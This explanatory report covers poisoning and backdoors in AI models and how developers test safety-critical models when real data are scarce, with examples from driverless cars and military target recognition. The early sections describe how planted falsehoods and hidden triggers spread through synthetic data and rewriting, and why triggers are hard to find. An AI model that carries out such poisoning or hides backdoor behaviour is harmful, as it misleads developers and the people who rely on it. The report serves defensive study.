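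Planted falsehoods rarely come up, mainly because few people ask about the subject they concern. In the question collections that Liang and colleagues examined, at most 0.24% of the questions were about that subject. A specialised developer has less protection. If an attacker has planted falsehoods about tanks and a defence company uses the model to write thousands of examples about tanks, the falsehoods will keep appearing in those examples.

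Synthetic data stopped the ordinary attacks that Liang and colleagues tried, but not the one they designed to spread. In three tests of its most infectious version, the planted content appeared in 62% to 88% of the generated answers, even though the questions had nothing to do with it. The researchers report that models trained on those answers could become about as corrupted as the original model.

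Developers also use language models to rewrite web text before training on it. In this case the generator may be clean while its input is poisoned. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite documents containing planted text and checked what remained:

| Planted content | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| False or biased claims in ordinary prose | 65.3% |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
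| Random characters | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed most of the odd-looking text, including the trigger tested, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning and drops text that doesn't contribute to it. Well-written falsehoods usually survived because they are part of the meaning. A developer who relies on rewriting may end up with text that reads better but is still wrong. Generated data may also carry traits that a reader wouldn't notice, as in the owl experiment.

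### Provenance, filtering and trusted data

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the planted examples before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. This advantage helps only developers who can inspect both. Companies that train on Ukraine's battlefield platform, for instance, can't copy the footage out, so they depend heavily on the ministry's checks.

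Provenance records show where each item came from, who changed it and when. In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, a University of Southampton policy blog, Sackley cites the 250-document study as a reason to pay far more attention to these records. He describes the poisoned model as having "over 13 billion parameters", but 13 billion was the largest size tested. For synthetic images, a useful record would include the simulator's version, the 3D model and the settings. With these records, a developer who finds a corrupt source can remove everything that came from it and retrain.

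Provenance records can't show that an item is true, and a trusted supplier may pass on corrupted data without knowing it. There is also little evidence of how much protection these records give. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, but didn't test the idea.

Filters have had mixed results in tests. The Dolma 3 filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed 92.8% of such pages with their original comments, so they evidently discard most pages of this kind without detecting the planted text. Liang and colleagues tried a filter that looks for sudden changes in how predictable the text is. It caught 87% of planted passages inserted at random points but only 29% of those that had been disguised, and it wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples.

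Those false alarms add a lot of work when few examples are poisoned. In a dataset of 5,000 examples with 100 planted ones, the filter would find 29 of the disguised passages and flag about 670 clean examples. Someone would have to check roughly 700 examples to find the 29, and the other 71 planted examples would stay in the data.

A developer can also finish training on a smaller dataset from a source known to be clean. In Graf's largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the heaviest poisoning raised the preference for the favoured company by 19.0 points, and fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the increase to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, it fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. But TechSpot reports that neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompt repaired Alber's medical models. Perhaps general instructions contain too little about the affected medical subjects to correct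 what the models had learned.

A developer cannot get a trusted subset from the same dataset by random sampling alone. If 2.5% of the dataset is poisoned, 100 randomly chosen items have only an 8% chance of containing no poisoned ones. The developer has to take items from a separate source or verify each one, and trusted real examples are scarce in the fields that rely on synthetic data.

Checking a model's answers avoids having to find the planted examples. Alber and colleagues built a program that compares medical phrases in an answer with a verified medical database. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, an article on the technology site Hackster, the program could catch about nine-tenths of the harmful content. This method requires a reliable database, which exists for many drugs and diseases, but an army may not have one for a new weapon.

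### Searching for hidden triggers

Inspecting a model for a backdoor is difficult because the tester doesn't know what to look for. If a trigger consists of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. Guessing a similar phrase doesn't help much either. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the real trigger, the models mostly behaved normally.

Another approach is to examine the weights. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* suggests that poisoned fine-tuning may shift a model's weights in a recognisable way. Such a shift is only a possible warning sign, and a developer would presumably need a clean model for comparison.

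The National Academies recommend using ordinary computer security to make the data hard to reach, and monitoring the model in use for signs of failing performance. Testers can simulate a backdoor attack to check whether the monitor detects it. Monitoring doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it can reveal a problem only after the model has started to fail, which may be too late if the model is guiding a weapon.

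## How to test a model when real test data are scarce

A developer who trains a model on synthetic images of a missile launcher because real ones are scarce will also have few real images to test it with. If there are only 12, each one used for training leaves one fewer for testing. If nobody has photographed the launcher under a camouflage net, that view will be missing from both the training and test sets, so the test won't show whether the model fails on it.

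Cross-validation lets a developer use every image in a small collection for both training and testing. With 12 images, the developer trains 12 models, each on a different set of 11, and tests each model on the image left out of its training. But the results come from 12 models that differ slightly from the one that goes into service, and they still don't measure performance on the missing view.

### What a test without failures proves

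Suppose a model fails in a share p of all cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say only that the rate is below 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the model has to pass about 30,000 trials without a failure.

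The rule is common in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also applies to subgroups. Subgroups matter when targets are rare. If a model gets all 10,000 images in a test right, its overall failure rate is probably below 0.03%, but if only ten of those images show launchers, it could still miss up to 26% of launchers. With 12 launcher images, the limit would still be 22%. These two limits come from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of trials, because the rule is a poor approximation for fewer than about 30 trials.

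The number 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels, which amounts to replacing 3 with 4.6 for 99% confidence and with 0.7 for 50%. Failures during the test also raise the limit:

| Failures in the test | Upper limit after n trials | Limit after 300 trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
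|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 3.5% | 105,000 |

A developer who finds a failure will usually want to fix it and continue testing. After the fix, the earlier trials are tests of a different model, so strictly speaking the count of trials starts again from zero.

The trials also have to be independent, and images from the same drone flight are not independent of each other. A rough correction is to divide the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per flight and ρ is the correlation between results from the same flight. With 30 images from each of ten flights and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 images count as about 19 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to roughly 15%.

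A test may also show no failures because nobody would have noticed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. To spot a target-recognition model's mistakes, someone has to find out what each object really was, which is easy on a test range but often impossible in a war.

### Driverless miles

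In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because the fleet would have to cause about 96 deaths first. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test-driving before they released the cars.

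Fleets are now much larger. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. That is very close to the number in the RAND calculation, which assumes no deaths, but there has been a death in those miles. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. This death counts because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and each further death adds roughly 140 million.

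The fleet could cover that distance fairly soon. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the fleet added about 50 million miles in the latest quarter. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would still take more than 40 years. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to assess deaths separately. The benchmark may also be too lenient. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites researcher Philip Koopman's estimate that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths, which would raise the failure-free requirement to 600 million miles.

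Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they are easier to test. In three of its areas, Waymo recorded no crash with a serious injury or death that met its criteria. The rule of three shows how much this proves in each:

| Area | Miles without a driver | Serious crashes per million miles, human drivers | 95% upper limit for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
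| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles result is strong evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver there. The Austin result is barely sufficient evidence, and the Atlanta result is inconclusive. Waymo estimated that an average driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the 5.4 million miles the Atlanta fleet had driven by then. With that average, a driver would have had none about 30% of the time.

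These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't count a crash as serious until it has obtained a police report. The miles also come from many software versions, so they don't show how safe any single version is. An independent study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the general result. It examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But Clubic adds that the crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers, so a good average can hide a city where the cars do no better.

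Waymo's data come from surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, so nobody can use them to calculate how its cars would perform on an icy motorway. Still, few developers of safety-critical models will ever have this much evidence. For example, if an army test-fires 30 guided missiles and all of them succeed, it has shown only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

### Searching a simulator for failures

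Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials. It can do three different jobs, and each requires something different of the simulator.

The least demanding use of synthetic data in testing is to find failures. A search program starts with a scene the model classifies correctly, such as a tank seen from the left at noon. It then varies the light, angle and background, and keeps the changes that reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. After a few thousand steps, it may reach a scene in which the model classifies the tank as a lorry. Random testing could take millions of images to find the same scene.

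A simulator used to search for failures only has to reproduce the causes of the failures it finds. Testers can check each one by recreating the scene with a real vehicle, so a false discovery wastes time but doesn't make anyone overconfident. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the simulator may leave out the cause of a real failure, as it would if nobody had modelled the metal sheds on Russian tanks. Testers also can't calculate a failure rate from the search, because it deliberately selects difficult scenes.

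### Oversampling dangerous cases

Testers can estimate a failure rate from deliberately difficult cases if they correct for how rare those cases are. The method is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the frequency of a situation x in the real world and q(x) its frequency in the simulation. Each simulated trial gets the weight p(x)/q(x), and the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · Fᵢ

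where Fᵢ is 1 if trial i ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 5% of those cases and has no other accidents. The true failure rate is 5 in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about five million trips to produce 25 failures. If the testers put the pedestrian in half of all simulated trips, 1,000 trips contain about 500 such encounters and 25 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

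25 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 5 in a million

This requires one five-thousandth as many trips. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a learned version of this approach made testing driverless cars 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The simulator has to meet stricter conditions here than in a search. It must produce failures about as often as the real world would in the same situation, and the simulated trials must include every kind of situation in which the model can fail. The testers also need to know p(x), which has to come from real recordings. If they assume that pedestrians step out on one trip in 10,000 and the real frequency is one in 2,000, the estimate will be five times too low, and more simulation will not correct it. Where the dangerous situation has hardly ever occurred, simulation can supply the failures, but the testers still have too little real data to calculate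 the weights reliably.

### Correcting a large cheap test with a small real one

Prediction-powered inference doesn't require the simulator to be accurate. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2023 for a slightly different problem, in which researchers have a great deal of unlabelled real data, a model that predicts the labels, and a small sample that people have labelled. The same arithmetic works for a simulator. Testers run N simulated trials and n real ones, and also recreate each of the n real trials in the simulator. With s for a simulated result and y for a real one (1 for failure, 0 for success), the estimated failure rate is

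average of s over the N simulated trials + average of (y − s) over the n pairs

The second term measures how far the simulator is off and corrects for it. Suppose a model fails in 4% of 100,000 simulated trials, and 500 pairs turn out like this:

| | Passes in simulation | Fails in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in reality | 470 | 5 |
| Fails in reality | 10 | 15 |

In ten pairs only the real trial failed, and in five only the simulated one did. The correction is (10 − 5)/500 = 1 percentage point, so the estimate is 5%. Its variance is roughly

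Var(s)/N + Var(y − s)/n

which here gives a 95% margin of about 1.5 percentage points. The 500 real trials alone would give the same 5% with a margin of 1.9 points. The simulation was therefore worth nearly 300 extra real trials, which is useful but much less than its 100,000 runs might suggest.

If the simulated failures had nothing to do with the real ones, the margin would grow to about 2.6 points, wider than it would be without the simulator. A later version of the method avoids most of this loss of precision by giving a poor simulator less weight. In both versions, a bad simulator widens the margin but doesn't bias the result.

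The guarantee holds only if the real trials are a random sample of the conditions of use and the simulated trials follow the same mix of conditions. If testers adjust the simulator to match the 500 pairs, they need new pairs for the correction, because the original pairs would make the simulator's remaining error look too small.

The method is still subject to the rule of three. Even if all 500 pairs agree, the model could still pass in simulation but fail in reality in up to 0.6% of cases. A million more simulated trials wouldn't lower that limit, so a developer who must show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 needs tens of thousands of real trials or some other argument for trusting the simulator.

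### Checking the simulator against paired trials

Paired trials are also the best check on a simulator that testers use for other purposes. Testers should compare the pairs case by case, because the overall failure rates can match even when the failures differ. For example, a model could fail 5% of trials both in the simulator and on a test range, but only in fog in the simulator and only in low sun on the range. Testers who relied on the average would fix the fog problem and miss the low-sun one.

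Testers check a search by recreating a sample of the failures it found and counting how many also happen in reality. For importance sampling, they need pairs of simulated and real runs in the dangerous situations themselves, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian, because agreement on easy trips is little evidence of agreement in dangerous ones. When a situation is too dangerous or expensive to stage at all, testers can compare intermediate quantities, such as braking distance or the strength of a radar echo, but this is weaker evidence.

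In each pair of measured and simulated data, the simulation must be one that developers could have produced before taking the measurement. The SAMPLE radar pairs don't meet this condition, because the laboratory used information from the measurements to refine its simulations. Good agreement on such pairs doesn't show how well the simulator would have predicted a vehicle that nobody had measured.

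Generative models that produce test data need testing too. The National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023) recommends rigorous testing of any data generator that the US Air Force uses in its own tests, because generated data can look valid and still be wrong. A generator may leave out rare events that are critical to a mission, and it tends to produce typical cases, while testers often want extreme ones. The chapter also describes benefits, including quick exploration of many situations, and advises comparing the cost with that of live testing.

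### Test images from the training generator

A synthetic test is least informative if its images come from the same generator as the training images. For example, a false radar echo from a faulty 3D model of a tank appears in both the training set and the test set. An AI model that relies on this echo gets every test image right and may fail on every real tank. The test measures how well the model has learned the generator, including its mistakes. Jeong's detector is an extreme case, since it was almost perfect on images from its own game engine but did very badly on real photographs.

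Testing with a second simulator helps only to the extent that it differs from the first. MOCEM and Salsa calculate radar echoes differently, but the French researchers gave both the same 3D models, so comparing their results would not reveal a plate at the wrong angle in those models. A test set made by another team from its own 3D models would be more independent. Using the same generator for training and test data is less of a problem when developers only want to compare two versions of an AI model, although the test can still favour the version that has learned more of the generator's quirks.

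Developers can also make a small real test set less reliable by using it too often. Suppose they try 20 models that are all right 90% of the time and test each on 100 images. Chance alone moves each score by about three points, and if these chance errors are independent, the best score will typically be between 95% and 96%. A developer who picks that model and reports its score overstates its accuracy by more than five points. Developers can avoid this by choosing the model on other data and keeping some real images unused until the final test. This is difficult with only 12 images, but a handful of unused real images may be more informative than thousands from the generator that produced the training data.

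### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Since no test can cover every situation, developers also try to build systems that recognise inputs unlike their training data and hand them to a person. A classifier's confidence is a poor sign of whether an input is familiar, because it can be high even for an object that fits none of the classifier's categories. The National Academies said in 2023 that AI models can't robustly detect data from outside their training distribution.

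A common alternative compares a new image's features, f(x), with those of the training images. The developer calculates the average features μₖ of each class and the way features normally vary, Σ. The distance of a new image from the nearest class is then

D(x) = minₖ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)

and the system flags the image if D(x) exceeds a threshold. This works best for classes with plenty of examples. With a dozen launchers, the average is so uncertain that the system may flag real launchers as unfamiliar. It also fails if the features ignore whatever is new about the object. A model that recognises tanks by their tracks may place an unknown tracked vehicle right in the middle of the tanks.

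As with rare targets, most alarms will be false. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the threshold catches 80% of those but flags 5% of familiar inputs, fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more unfamiliar inputs.

The detector is also difficult to test, because developers don't have the unfamiliar inputs it is meant to catch. They can leave one class, such as the T-62, out of training and see whether the detector flags it, but that shows little about how it would handle other unfamiliar inputs. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that in some general settings no learning method can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs of every kind.

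The National Academies consider another method, conformal inference, promising for testing. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The developer takes n labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on and gives each a score of 1 − p(y | x), which is high when the model found the right answer unlikely. To reach 95%, the developer sorts the scores and takes the one at position

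(n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up

as the threshold. For a new image, the set includes every class whose score is no higher than that. With 19 examples, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. With 12, the formula asks for the 13th score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every class and is useless. The guarantee also holds only on average, and only while new images come from the same distribution as the examples. It can't protect against the very shifts that cause the worst failures.

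A warning is useful only if the system can respond to it safely. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Brookings reports that the car's software had classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle. Those changes could have served as a warning, but the automatic braking was disengaged and the car depended on a safety driver.

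### Monitoring after release

A model can also get worse after it passes its tests. The National Academies mention gradual causes such as dirt on a sensor and changes in the landscape, as well as updates to a sensor's software. Operators can monitor for this continuously by comparing the features of recent inputs with those from the test period, which requires no labels. But this can raise false alarms, since not every change in the inputs harms accuracy. It can also miss a fall in accuracy that comes without an obvious change in the inputs, for example when an army sells its trucks to a haulage firm and the same trucks are no longer military.

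Measuring accuracy in use requires people to check a sample of the answers, and rare failures make this slow. Suppose a model's failure rate doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, and people check 100 random answers a day. Over 30 days they should find about six failures instead of three. But about one month in 12 would contain six or more even if the rate hadn't changed, so they would need several months of checks to be reasonably sure that it had. They also have to sample the cases in which the model raised no alarm, because they can't find missed targets by checking only its alarms.

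Monitoring can also lead operators to restrict a system before an accident. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around construction sites, although federal data showed no related incident in Phoenix. Such problems are more common than deaths or serious injuries, so they can give an earlier warning if someone records them.

### What laws and standards require

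The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit legal requirements for data quality. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and say how they will address them. The article sets no minimum number of examples or maximum failure rate.

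These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a missile's target-recognition model. Article 10 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws.

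As adopted in 2024, Article 10 mentioned synthetic data only as an alternative to sensitive personal data. A developer could use records of people's ethnicity or health to look for bias only if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. The article set no separate test of how realistic synthetic data are, although the general requirement of representative data would presumably cover them. *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, Mantellassi's report on a UN seminar held in October 2024, says that some people see synthetic data as a convenient way to comply with strict rules, while others want new rules because synthetic data carry many of the same risks as real data. The seminar reached no consensus.

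The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for assessing whether weapons under that office's oversight have met standards for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, including possible action by an adversary. The directive has no separate standard for synthetic data. A test using only simulated images would be hard to reconcile with "realistic operational conditions", but the phrase leaves room for judgement. The directive wouldn't have governed the false report about the Chinese ship, because a chatbot that summarises intelligence isn't a weapon.

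Recent US policy favours speed. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to cut its staff to 46, about half its previous size. In his AI strategy of January 2026, he argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and he set up a team that could waive internal requirements not fixed by statute. Meeting the 2023 directive's demands therefore depends heavily on how much testing the department still chooses to do.

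Britain's defence ministry published its main rules on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. They apply to all AI in defence, not only weapons, and cover each system from planning to disposal. Teams must justify their data and test evidence for the intended use instead of meeting a fixed numerical standard. A team that relied on a simulator would have to justify that choice in the same way.

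Car makers face more specific demands on simulation. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, manufacturers can use virtual tests as evidence only if they show that the simulation is credible. They have to document what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its software is sound, whether its users are competent and whether it suits the purpose. The accuracy check is close to the paired comparison described above, but manufacturers have to justify the required accuracy case by case. An international specification, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers the datasets behind AI in road vehicles. It treats a dataset much like a safety-related component, with its own requirements, checks and maintenance, and calls for developers to analyse how faults in it could lead to harm.

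### The case for faster fielding

Demanding more evidence before release can also lead to deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that driverless cars released early might improve faster and so save more lives overall. *The Enemy of Good*, a later RAND study, compared releasing the cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect, and found that earlier release would save more lives, possibly many more. About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024. If cars that cause 10% fewer deaths did a tenth of the driving, they would save roughly 390 lives a year, before any further improvement.

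It is hard to confirm that the cars are 10% safer. Using Kalra and Paddock's method, I calculate that it would take more than 20 billion miles of driving. The people who decide on early release will therefore have to rely on injury data, simulations and engineering judgement. The argument for early release also assumes that cars learn from experience on the road and that the public tolerates the crashes. RAND itself warns that a backlash could stop the industry. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe the choice as one between smaller short-term risks and possibly larger long-term gains.

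Armed forces have another reason to hurry, because drone designs can change before a long test ends. Delay leaves soldiers with their existing weapons and procedures, which also lead to mistakes. A country under attack can reasonably accept a higher failure rate than a taxi company can.

The argument for early use is weaker for weapons than for cars. Police and insurers record road accidents, so a dangerous car will probably show up in the statistics. After a strike, it may be impossible to establish what the target was, and the people who bear the risk of a mistake have no say in the decision. Without reliable records of failures, early fielding doesn't produce the learning that RAND's argument depends on.

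A limited release can supply some of this evidence. An army could first use a new recognition model only to suggest targets, have analysts identify each object independently, and later check a random sample against better images. If 3,000 independent suggestions were all correct, the share of wrong suggestions would probably be below 1 in 1,000 under those conditions. This check would not measure how many targets the model had missed, so the analysts would also have to search some of the images in which it had found nothing.
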